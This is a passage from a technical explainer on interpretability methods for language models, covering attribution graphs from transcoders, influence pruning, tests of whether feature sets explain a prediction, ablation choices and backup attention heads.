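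Replacing the MLPs with the transcoders gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the two probably agree more often on ordinary text. Still, this much disagreement makes the replacement a poor basis for explaining the original's prediction on any one of the test prompts.

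Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They add the transcoders' errors back at every layer and token position, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their original values. The local model then has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model on that prompt.

Freezing also makes the edges exact within the local model. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own activation threshold, so the input to a feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier layers. The edge from feature s to feature t is

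edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (direct weight from s to t)

The direct weight measures what s contributes to t's input, summed over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, except routes through other features. The score that Marks and colleagues use also includes t's effect on the output. Here, a separate calculation finds how much s's contribution matters to the prediction.

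The exact match in outputs is not evidence that the local model works like the original, because the error terms would correct any difference. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which is guaranteed to be exact only at the point around which it is built. If the transcoders use different intermediate steps from the MLPs, the edges describe the transcoders' steps.

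### Reading an attribution graph

The nodes of the resulting attribution graph are active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, error nodes and output logits. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoders can't show what produced them.

In one example, the 18-layer model continues the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right place, and these activate features that promote "DAG". A ranked list would contain the same features, but it wouldn't show that the "Digital" features matter because they activate features that promote a D.

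Three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. When such features play the same role on the prompt, Ameisen and colleagues merge them by hand into a "supernode". They tried several automatic methods, but none covered all the groupings they needed.

Cross-layer transcoders also reduce the number of duplicate features. A model often amplifies the same information at successive layers, so per-layer transcoders find a series of near-identical features, each activating the next. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders had a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. In another comparison on one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

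The shorter cross-layer graph may leave out real steps, however. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this, so it is wrong about the mechanism if the original model works that way.

### Pruning by influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues decide which nodes to keep by calculating each node's total influence on the output across all paths through the graph.

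1. Take the absolute value of every edge.
2. Divide each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that they become shares adding up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
3. Add up the paths of every length: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
4. Read off each node's influence on the output logits, weighted by their probabilities.
5. Keep the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total, then prune the remaining edges in a similar way with a threshold of 98%.

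In the model with U, V and W, W receives 2 from U and 4 from V, so U's share is 1/3 and V's is 2/3. V receives all its input from U, and the output receives all its input from W. The influences are therefore 1 for W, 2/3 for V, and 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 for U. These are proportional to the ablation effects of 3, 2 and 3 because this example is linear and has no opposing effects.

Taking absolute values discards the direction of each effect. If a feature receives +5 from one source and −4 from another, their shares are 5/9 and 4/9, even though one activates the feature and the other suppresses it. A node with high influence may therefore make the predicted token less likely.

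With the default thresholds, pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. The table shows how the node threshold affected the graph for another acronym prompt.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from nodes in the graph, with pruned nodes counting as errors. This score is different from the completeness ratio defined earlier, and higher is better. A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of the output's influence that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens. If V in the example were an error node, two thirds of the influence would start there, and the replacement score would be 1/3.

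On one prompt, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37), because errors can enter at more points along longer paths.

Error nodes can also make a graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt written in scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the prompt.

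### What a graph costs

A full graph needs one backward pass per active feature, because each feature is the target of its own set of edges. At 88 active features per token, a 20-token prompt needs about 1,800 backward passes, compared with one for node attributions alone. Researchers can save computation by starting at the output and tracing back only from the most influential features found so far. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

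Training the transcoders takes much more computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and about 3,800 hours for a 9-billion-parameter one. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides an open library that builds the graphs from existing transcoders.

It's less clear how much of this training is necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders gave better results than neurons, but only after setting weakly active neurons to zero. Arora and colleagues object that the obvious comparison would put all the neurons through the same tracing procedure.

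### Checking the graph in the original model

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in that model. This is harder than an ordinary ablation because a cross-layer feature contributes to several layers. If a researcher changes a feature's contribution at layers 2 and 3, the change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3, and the intervention would apply that part twice. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edited MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let only the later layers recompute.

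In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for the final 6 in 36 changed the answer to 98, which has the same tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. This fits the graph well, but the same edit to the 9 in 59 gave 91 rather than 92, which would have the last digit of 6 + 6.

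These checks provide limited evidence. A direct edge is almost certain to pass, because the experiment freezes attention and measures the same linear effect from which the edge was calculated. Checking whether the effect continues to later features and the output is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues also usually reversed activations instead of setting them to zero, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Such a test can confirm the direction of an effect but gives little evidence of its size under ordinary ablation.

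They also tested the 18-layer model more systematically by ablating every feature on 20 prompts and measuring the KL divergence between the original and edited predictions. A feature's influence in the graph predicted this divergence best, followed by its direct edge to the output, then its activation. For effects between features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured change in the later feature.

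A third test made the same edits in the local replacement model and the original model, and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. At that similarity, even the best rescaling of the replacement model's change leaves 36% of the squared size of the original model's change unexplained. The match got worse over later layers, especially in the size of the changes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, because it doesn't adjust when the state grows or shrinks.

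The local graph is therefore fairly reliable for effects between features in nearby layers, but much less reliable when the features are many layers apart. These tests froze attention in the original model too, so this conclusion applies only to effects that don't depend on changes in attention.

### What frozen attention leaves out

When attention is frozen, a graph can show what information moved between two tokens, but it leaves out why the model moved it, which is most of the explanation for some predictions.

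For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. But in the known mechanism for this kind of repetition, attention heads attend to a token that followed an earlier "Aunt", and the graph doesn't show that step.

The same happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features on the correct option, but not to anything that identifies 1945 as the right year. In a separate investigation, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

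Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know why the "unable to answer" features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin".

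### Adding attention to the graph

An attention score is the product of a query from one token and a key from another. If we write both tokens' internal states as sums of features, and ignore biases and errors, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ fⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Here i runs over the features at the attending token, j runs over those at the token it attends to, and W combines the head's query and key weights. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a large term might pair a feature for the current word being "Aunt" with a feature at "Sally" for the previous word being "Aunt". The sum is difficult to analyze because it has so many terms. With 100 active features at each token, one head has 10,000 pairs for those two tokens alone.

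*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these interactions to attribution graphs. This addresses the largest gap in the original method.

Other researchers replace the attention layer with a substitute that is easier to interpret. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trains a substitute with many more heads than the original, only a few of which are active at each token. Anthropic's researchers describe another substitute, the multitoken transcoder, on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Each of its features has its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns.

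A third approach changes the language model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that each token attends to few others. Across ten graphs, accounting for 90% of an edge took on average 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer attention heads than in ordinary GPT-2. These graphs describe the retrained model, so they don't necessarily explain the original model's predictions.

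### When an ablation changes which features are active

Edges also depend on the assumption that the same features stay active after an intervention. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tests this assumption for TopK SAEs, which give every feature a score, keep the k highest positive scores as activations, and set the rest to zero. The public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token.

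Suppose k is 2 and three features have scores of 5, 1.1 and 1.0, so the first two are active. An ablation in the previous layer lowers the second score by 0.2, to 0.9, so the third feature takes its place. The second feature's activation falls from 1.1 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 1.0. An ordinary graph predicts only that the second feature's activation falls by 0.2.

Changing one feature often changes which features the SAE at the next layer selects. Li tested this on five public pairs of SAEs, each covering two neighbouring layers of a small Pythia model. Setting one feature to zero changed the selection in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. Reducing a feature by only a tenth still changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

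Li's remedy is to add the predicted change to every feature's score, including the scores of inactive features, and then apply the TopK rule again. The paper measures a prediction's error relative to the size of the true change in activations, so predicting no change gives an error of 1. On layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, reapplying the rule lowered the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. The advantage shrank when Li ablated several features together, and with all 16 active features ablated, reapplying the rule did slightly worse than the ordinary graph.

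The problem is much smaller for SAEs in which activations rise smoothly from zero. For one pair of these SAEs, the ordinary graph's median error was 0.075, and selecting again lowered it to 0.022. The transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* have a threshold at which activations jump, so they could have a similar problem, but Li didn't test that type.

Better predictions of the activations did not give better predictions of the model's output. For subject-verb agreement, Li inserted the predicted activations into Pythia-70M and compared the resulting change in logit difference with the actual change caused by the ablation.

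| Prediction | Average error, in logits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary graph | 0.146 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |
| Selecting again | 0.285 |

The SAE error term explains this result. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction changes sharply, even if the model's internal state has barely changed. The error term changes in the opposite direction and cancels the excess. Li's test kept the error term at its original value, so the excess reached the output. Selecting features again predicts the SAE's representation of the new state, and that representation can change much more than the state itself.

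For the same reason, it's risky to trace an effect through a middle layer using only its features. When Li predicted the middle layer's features and then used them to predict the third layer's, the error was 0.884 for the ordinary graph and 0.999 with reselection. Using one gradient through both layers, without converting to features in between, reduced the error to 0.053.

The cutoff also affects comparisons between SAEs. Li trained several SAEs on the same layers from different random initializations and tried to express one SAE's graph in terms of another's features. Using all of the second SAE's features recovered 85% of the graph, but using only the selected ones recovered 47%. Adding back the 10% of unselected features nearest the cutoff made up 73% of the difference. Two graphs of the same computation can therefore look different because different features narrowly missed selection.

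Rerunning the model is usually the better way to find out which features an ablation changes. For 48 interventions at one token position, exact recomputation took 2.93 milliseconds on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 10.3 for Li's method. On a laptop-class Apple chip, Li's method was first faster at 192 interventions, but on the A100 it was still slower at 768, the largest number Li timed.

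## Testing whether the set explains the prediction

Attribution, search and graph methods each produce a hypothesis about which set of features caused the prediction. Researchers can test such a hypothesis in five ways.

| Test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Measure faithfulness and completeness on new prompts | The set does well only on the prompts used to find it |
| Compare it with matched random sets | Random sets do about as well |
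| Remove each member in turn | Dropping a member changes nothing or raises the score |
| Check unrelated predictions | Ablating the set damages them just as much |
| Put an interval around every figure | The interval includes the value expected by chance |

This list isn't an official standard. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, reports that there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general.

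### New prompts

A set of features usually scores better on the prompts used to select it than on others, because the selection partly fits quirks of those prompts. The researcher should therefore measure faithfulness and completeness on prompts not used in the search. If the researcher uses a second group of prompts to choose the size of the set, the final test should use a third.

The difficulty of the test depends on how much the new prompts differ from the original ones. For subject-verb agreement, a new sentence structure is a much harder test than new nouns in the same template. The GPT-2 set that scored −0.62 on sentences with three people failed a test of the harder kind. Even a change of word order can affect the score. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that the attention heads Wang and colleagues had identified for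 indirect objects scored consistently higher when the correct name came second in the sentence than when it came first. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), which tests circuits on their worst cases, likewise found that a small change in the input can stop a circuit from explaining the model's behavior.

To explain one prediction, the researcher has to write the new prompts. Some should keep the supposed reason and change everything else. For example, if the California feature helped the model answer "Sacramento" in the prompt about Kobe Bryant, it should still help when the question is reworded. Other prompts should remove the reason, as Templeton and colleagues did by asking about the team's rival. If the explanation fails on the reworded prompts, the effect measured on the original prompt still holds, but the explanation is narrower than it seemed.

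### Matched random sets

A set of features needs a matched control, just as a single feature does, because a faithfulness of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what a random set would score.

The random sets should have the same number of features as the real one, at the same layers and token positions, with similar activations. Even then, the total edits may differ in size. Ablating several features at one position changes the internal state by

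edit = Σ (rᵢ − fᵢ)vᵢ

The length of this vector, the edit norm, depends on the angles between the features. If two features each have an activation of 3, setting both to zero moves the state by 6 when they point the same way, by about 4.2 when they are perpendicular, and not at all when they are opposite. The researcher therefore has to calculate the norm for each random set and keep only the sets whose norm is close to that of the real set.

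Suppose the researcher draws 999 matched random sets and ablates each one separately, and 4 of them do at least as much damage as the real set. The p-value is then (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. If 300 of them had done as much damage, the real set would have failed the test. The researcher can test faithfulness the same way by keeping each random set and ablating everything else.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used random controls in one of the largest tests of this kind. They studied six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task they scored the units on 1,000 prompts using EAP-IG or RelP, and took the top 10% on each prompt. The task's set contained the units that made this list on at least half of the prompts. They then set those units to zero on 200 new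 prompts and calculated

necessity = (accuracy with a random set ablated − accuracy with the task's set ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

For example, if a model is 80% accurate when intact, 70% accurate without the random set and 20% accurate without the task's set, the necessity is 0.625. With EAP-IG, necessity averaged 0.56 when the units were attention heads and whole MLPs, and 0.49 when they were MLP neurons.

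Li and Subramani also tested SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. Necessity was between 0.57 and 0.75 on four tasks and near zero on the other two. One of the two was Boolean logic, where the intact model answered only 51% of true-or-false questions correctly. That is about chance, so ablating features could hardly lower its accuracy.

But their control for SAE features was easy to beat. They matched the random sets on number of features but not on activations or edit norm, and drew them from all features that received a score on at least one prompt. Many of these features were probably inactive on any given test prompt, so setting them to zero would have done nothing.

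A harder control is a set of the most active features, equal in size to the proposed set. If it explains the prediction as well as the proposed set, choosing features by their measured causal effects was no better than choosing them by activation.

### Removing each member

A set can pass both of these tests and still contain irrelevant features. Adding 50 irrelevant features to a good set of 50 would barely change its faithfulness, and the larger set would still easily beat random sets of 100. To find the irrelevant features, the researcher removes one feature at a time and measures faithfulness again.

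A member fails if dropping it makes no measurable difference. If faithfulness moves closer to 1 without it, the member was making the set behave less like the model. Features that can replace each other, like C and D in the five-feature model, will also fail when dropped one at a time. Before discarding the failed members, the researcher should therefore test the set with all of them removed together, or use Wang and colleagues' stricter test.

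Testing more members also tends to produce more false positives. With 50 irrelevant members and a 5% significance threshold, two or three would pass by chance. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues proposed formal statistical tests of necessity, sufficiency and minimality in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. When researchers screen thousands of neurons, *High-Dimensional Statistics* recommends methods designed for many simultaneous tests.

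### Unrelated predictions

If ablating a set damages every prediction the model makes, the set may contain general-purpose features that explain little about the prediction being studied. Li and Subramani measured this with a specificity gap, which is the fall in a task's accuracy from ablating its own set minus the average fall from ablating the other five tasks' sets. A gap of zero means ablating the task's own set lowered its accuracy no more than ablating the other sets did on average.

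| Units | Gap with EAP-IG, percentage points | Gap with RelP, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The heads and MLPs therefore passed the comparison with random sets but mostly failed this test. The sets for different tasks shared most of their members. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six sets. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which mainly attended to the start of the text.

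SAE features did about as well as neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, their average gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. The SAE sets were about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. But the sets were only partly specific to their tasks. On the four tasks where the sets mattered, ablating the task's own set removed between 55% and all of the accuracy, while ablating another task's set still removed 26% to 31%.

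Some of the specificity of SAE features may be trivial. A feature for arithmetic is probably off during a science question, so ablating it there can't damage the answer. A better test would ablate the features in the set where they are active and check unrelated predictions. For the Bryant prompt, that could mean ablating the California feature in a text about Californian weather and checking predictions that don't depend on the state.

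A feature that fails this test can still be a cause of the prediction. If the model needs a feature to write any grammatical sentence, it also needs that feature to write this one. The failure shows only that the feature doesn't explain why the model gave this answer rather than another.

### Putting an interval around a score

Repeating an ablation on the same prompt should give the same result, apart from small numerical differences, so the uncertainty in a score comes from the choice of prompts and replacement values. An interval shows how much the average score might change if the researcher drew new prompts and values from the same source.

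The simplest interval applies to any score between 0 and 1. With n independent prompts and an error rate of δ, its half-width is

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With this method, faithfulness measured on 100 prompts has a margin of error of ±0.14 at 95% confidence, so a score of 0.80 is hard to tell apart from 0.70. Reducing the margin to ±0.05 requires 738 prompts.

The formula assumes that the researcher fixed n in advance. But researchers often check the results as they arrive and stop when the score looks good, which makes a false success more likely. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest version spreads the 5% error rate over every possible stopping point, which increases the half-width from 0.03 to 0.07 at 2,000 prompts.

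Asiaee gets much narrower intervals from a method based on betting. For each possible average m, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m:

new capital = old capital × (1 + λ(score − m))

The bet λ can depend on earlier scores but not on the next one. If m is the true average, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The method therefore rejects any m against which the capital reaches 20. If every score is 1 and λ is 0.5, the capital from betting against m = 0.9 grows by 5% per prompt and passes 20 after 62 prompts. Scores that vary little give narrow intervals after few prompts.

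Asiaee tested sets of attention heads in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification by restoring the heads' activations in a corrupted prompt and measuring the share of the logit difference that returned.

| Heads in the set | Average recovery | Prompts needed to show at least 0.90, simple interval | Same, betting interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | more than 2,000 | 110 |
| 7 | 0.959 | more than 2,000 | 118 |
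| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 |

These intervals are precise, but restoration is still not a strict test. Three heads near the end of the process recover almost as much as all 13 because restoring them brings back the result of the earlier steps, as in the "Nobel Peace" example. The score also caps recovery at 1. If recovery is 1.5 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, the capped average is 0.75 and the uncapped average is 1, although the set was off by 0.5 on both. Scoring each prompt by the distance of its recovery from 1, capped at 1, would count both errors.

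Asiaee also ran 500 simulations per set-up to check how often the intervals contained the true value. The simple intervals always did, and the betting intervals did in 93% to 100% of runs. Most of the paper's experiments aim for 95%, so the betting intervals have much less room for error.

**Looking for failures.** A researcher who finds a weakness will want to test it more often, but this biases the average score. Suppose one kind of replacement prompt makes up 10% of the planned tests, and the set scores 0 on these and 1 on the rest, so the true average is 0.9. If those prompts make up 40% of the actual tests, the plain average falls to 0.6. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each result by its planned frequency divided by its actual frequency. The weights are 0.25 for the difficult tests and 1.5 for the others, which brings the average back to 0.9. In one experiment, this sampling roughly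 doubled the number of tests needed to confirm a good score, so it is more useful for finding failures than for confirming success.

**Choosing the best of many sets.** Suppose 20 sets all have a true faithfulness of 0.70, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best-scoring set will score about 0.79 on average, which overstates its faithfulness by 0.09. Measuring the chosen set again on new prompts removes this bias. Alternatively, the researcher can divide the interval's error rate by the number of sets (a Bonferroni correction). For 100 sets and 2,000 prompts, this increases the half-width of the fixed-size interval from 0.030 to 0.046.

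A better way to compare two sets is to run both on the same prompts and compute the interval for the difference between their scores. Asiaee did this for two ways of shrinking an image classifier, whose scores differed by 0.033. The simple interval was ±0.067, so the difference could have been due to chance. The betting interval was ±0.016, which ruled out zero.

### How the score depends on the ablation

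A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of experiment. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then varied the method on the indirect-object heads, which had originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Higher |
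| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower for components, no clear change for connections |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Calculate the average from more prompts | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below zero. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections at particular token positions, so ablating those connections is arguably the fairest test, and it gave a median score well over 100%. If they had used a different method, they might have trusted their circuit less or included different connections.

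This is because the type of ablation changes how much of the prediction the set has to account for. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the information that the next token is a name, so the set only has to determine which name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the set has to supply it too.

Miller and colleagues show that the choice of ablation can change which connections belong in a circuit. They use a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing its activation with that from another prompt changes nothing because the positions are the same, but setting it to zero breaks the program, so the connection belongs in the circuit only under zero ablation. An earlier study had graded three search methods against the zero-ablation circuit,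 although the methods replaced activations with those from other prompts, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to score connections directly and graded them against the circuit defined by that kind of replacement, all three found it perfectly.

The strength of the intervention also matters. Asiaee compared the image classifier with reduced versions that kept half the units in one layer, after swapping some of the units' activations with those from another image. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best reduced version agreed with the original 99% of the time. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%.

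Some conclusions are less fragile. Li and Subramani repeated their main tests with mean ablation instead of zero ablation. Average necessity changed from 0.56 to 0.59 for heads and MLPs with EAP-IG, and stayed at 0.49 for neurons. The neurons' specificity gap rose from 29.4 to 36.1 points, so the contrast between the two kinds of unit held.

### How the error terms limit the score

Keeping or ablating the SAE error terms changes the highest score a set can reach. Suppose the intact model has an output measure of 10, of which the features supply 6 and the error terms supply 4, with no interaction between them. A set that supplies half of the features' share could then get any of these scores:

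| Error terms | Calculation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, with no correction | 7/10 | 0.7 |
| Kept, and subtracted as part of the empty set | (7 − 4)/(10 − 4) | 0.5 |
| Ablated, compared with the intact model | 3/10 | 0.3 |
| Ablated, compared with all the features | 3/6 | 0.5 |

In the third row, even the full set of features would score only 0.6, so the researcher should also report the full set's score. The second and fourth rows agree here only because the two shares are additive.

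The SAEs that Li and Subramani used left between 6% (at the first layer) and 53% (at layer 22 of 26) of the variance on the task prompts unexplained. They kept the SAEs' errors at their original values, so the model could still use any information in them, which may make a set of features look less necessary than it is.

### Averages that hide failures

An average faithfulness of 1 doesn't mean that the set explains a typical prompt. A set that scores 1.8 on half of the prompts and 0.2 on the rest averages 1, but it is far off on every prompt.

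Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores for the indirect-object heads varied widely across prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores can become this extreme when the intact model barely prefers one name to the other, because calculating them then involves dividing by a number close to zero. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. The share of prompts with faithfulness between, say, 0.8 and 1.2 would also be informative.

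The result even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the set's are 2 and 4. Both pairs average 3, so dividing the averages gives exactly 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and calculating a percentage for each prompt gave substantially higher scores for their heads.

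A set chosen by averaging across prompts can also leave out units that matter on individual prompts. Li and Subramani measured the share of each prompt's top units that were also in the task's set. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% for heads and MLPs but only 3.9% for neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, the share averaged 17.3% for SAE features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of that difference came from the addition task.

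On the indirect-object task in that model, the shared set contained 256 SAE features, and ablating all of them left the accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features instead reduced the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary from prompt to prompt. This is plausible because the names vary. But each prompt's list was at least four times as long as the shared set, and they don't report ablating a random set of that size, so some of the drop may come from removing more features.

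This is a further reason to find and test the set on the prompt itself when the aim is to explain a single prediction.

### Which methods find faithful sets

Attribution and learned masks produced the most faithful circuits on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions were particularly effective additions in the competition based on this benchmark.

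If ablating a set changes the prediction, the set matters, but it may be only one of several faithful sets, and another method might find a quite different one. Li and Subramani compared the sets that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task and model. The average overlap (the number of shared units divided by the number in either set) was 0.23 for heads and MLPs and 0.16 for neurons. For heads and MLPs, EAP-IG's sets for two *different* tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

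The benchmark's second part tests the features. A researcher names a concept the model should use, finds the features that represent it, changes them, and checks whether the output changes as expected. Mueller and colleagues found that features trained with labelled examples of the concept did best, and that SAE features did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the internal state. This is fairly strong evidence against treating SAE features as the best units for an intervention. But supervised training needs a list of concepts in advance, which a researcher looking for unexpected causes of a prediction doesn't have.

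### Testing the SAE against random directions

All of these tests take the SAE's features as given. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether features built partly from random numbers would do just as well. They trained some SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in the normal way, and others with one part fixed at, or held close to, its random starting values.

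One test, causal editing, uses a learned mask to choose which features to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model say that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The table shows the results for one type of SAE at two layers of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Layer 12 | Layer 19 |
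|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Feature directions kept close to random starting values | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Feature directions fixed at random values | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.64 | 0.49 |

The paper's main comparison is 0.73 against 0.72, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs.

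The SAE that scored 0.73 was only partly random, so the result is weaker than "random features work as well as trained ones". Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which let them turn by up to 37 degrees. Turning that far is enough for a direction to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target. The encoder could also learn when each feature should be active. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the score to 0.68, and fixing the directions completely lowered it to 0.56.

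Second, an edit that did nothing would score 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for preserving the others, an average of 0.5. At layer 12, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above that baseline, and the SAE with fully random directions scored only 0.06 above it. At layer 19, every version scored about 0.5, so the test can hardly distinguish between them.

The criticism is more convincing for the other tests. When the SAE's directions were fixed at random, its best single feature identified concepts such as sentiment or programming language with 69% accuracy, against 72% for the trained SAE. The trained SAE's lead was also small with the best five features (85% to 80% at layer 12), which counts against the possible defence that SAE features represent concepts in groups.

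Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a model's internal state fairly well using directions that mostly differ from the ones that produced it.

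A proposed set can affect the prediction even if its features aren't the units the model uses, because ablating any direction that overlaps with one the model uses may have a causal effect. To check, a researcher can train a second SAE with fixed random directions, repeat the whole search, and compare sets of the same size with the error terms treated the same way. If the random directions give sets that are just as small and faithful, then the size and faithfulness of the original set are not evidence that the trained features are the units the model uses.

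## Backup features, interactions and misleading pathways

An exact ablation score can still mislead, because it depends on how the rest of the model responds to the removal. In the five-feature model, for example, keeping only B, C and E preserves 9 of the 10 points, but removing those three still leaves 4 because D replaces C.

### Redundant and dependent features

Single ablations overstate the effects of features that work only together. In the variant where C and D contribute C × D / 3, their separate effects sum to 6, although the pair supplies only 3 points. The gap between the joint effect and the separate ones is the interaction:

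interaction of i and j = effect of removing both − effect of removing i − effect of removing j

| How the pair supplies 3 points | Remove one | Remove the other | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, 1.5 each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both are needed | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| One is a backup for the other | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

As an example of the last row, suppose feature P has an activation of 3, feature Q in a later layer has an activation of max(0, 3 − P), and the output is P + Q. In the original run, Q is 0 and P accounts for the whole output of 3. If we remove P, Q rises to 3 and the output doesn't change. A researcher who considers only the features active in the original run will never test Q, and P will appear to have no effect.

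### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found backups of this kind in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object sentences, some attention heads do not normally copy the correct name to the output, but they start to when a researcher ablates the heads that usually copy it.

Compensation by later heads can reverse a ranking. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) separately replaced the activations of the usual heads and the backup heads with those from another prompt. The effect was 0.14 for the usual heads and 0.74 for the backups. With some of the later heads held at their original values so that they could not compensate, the effect was 1.16 for the usual heads and 0.60 for the backups. The effect of 0.74 also suggests that the backups already contribute something in the intact model.

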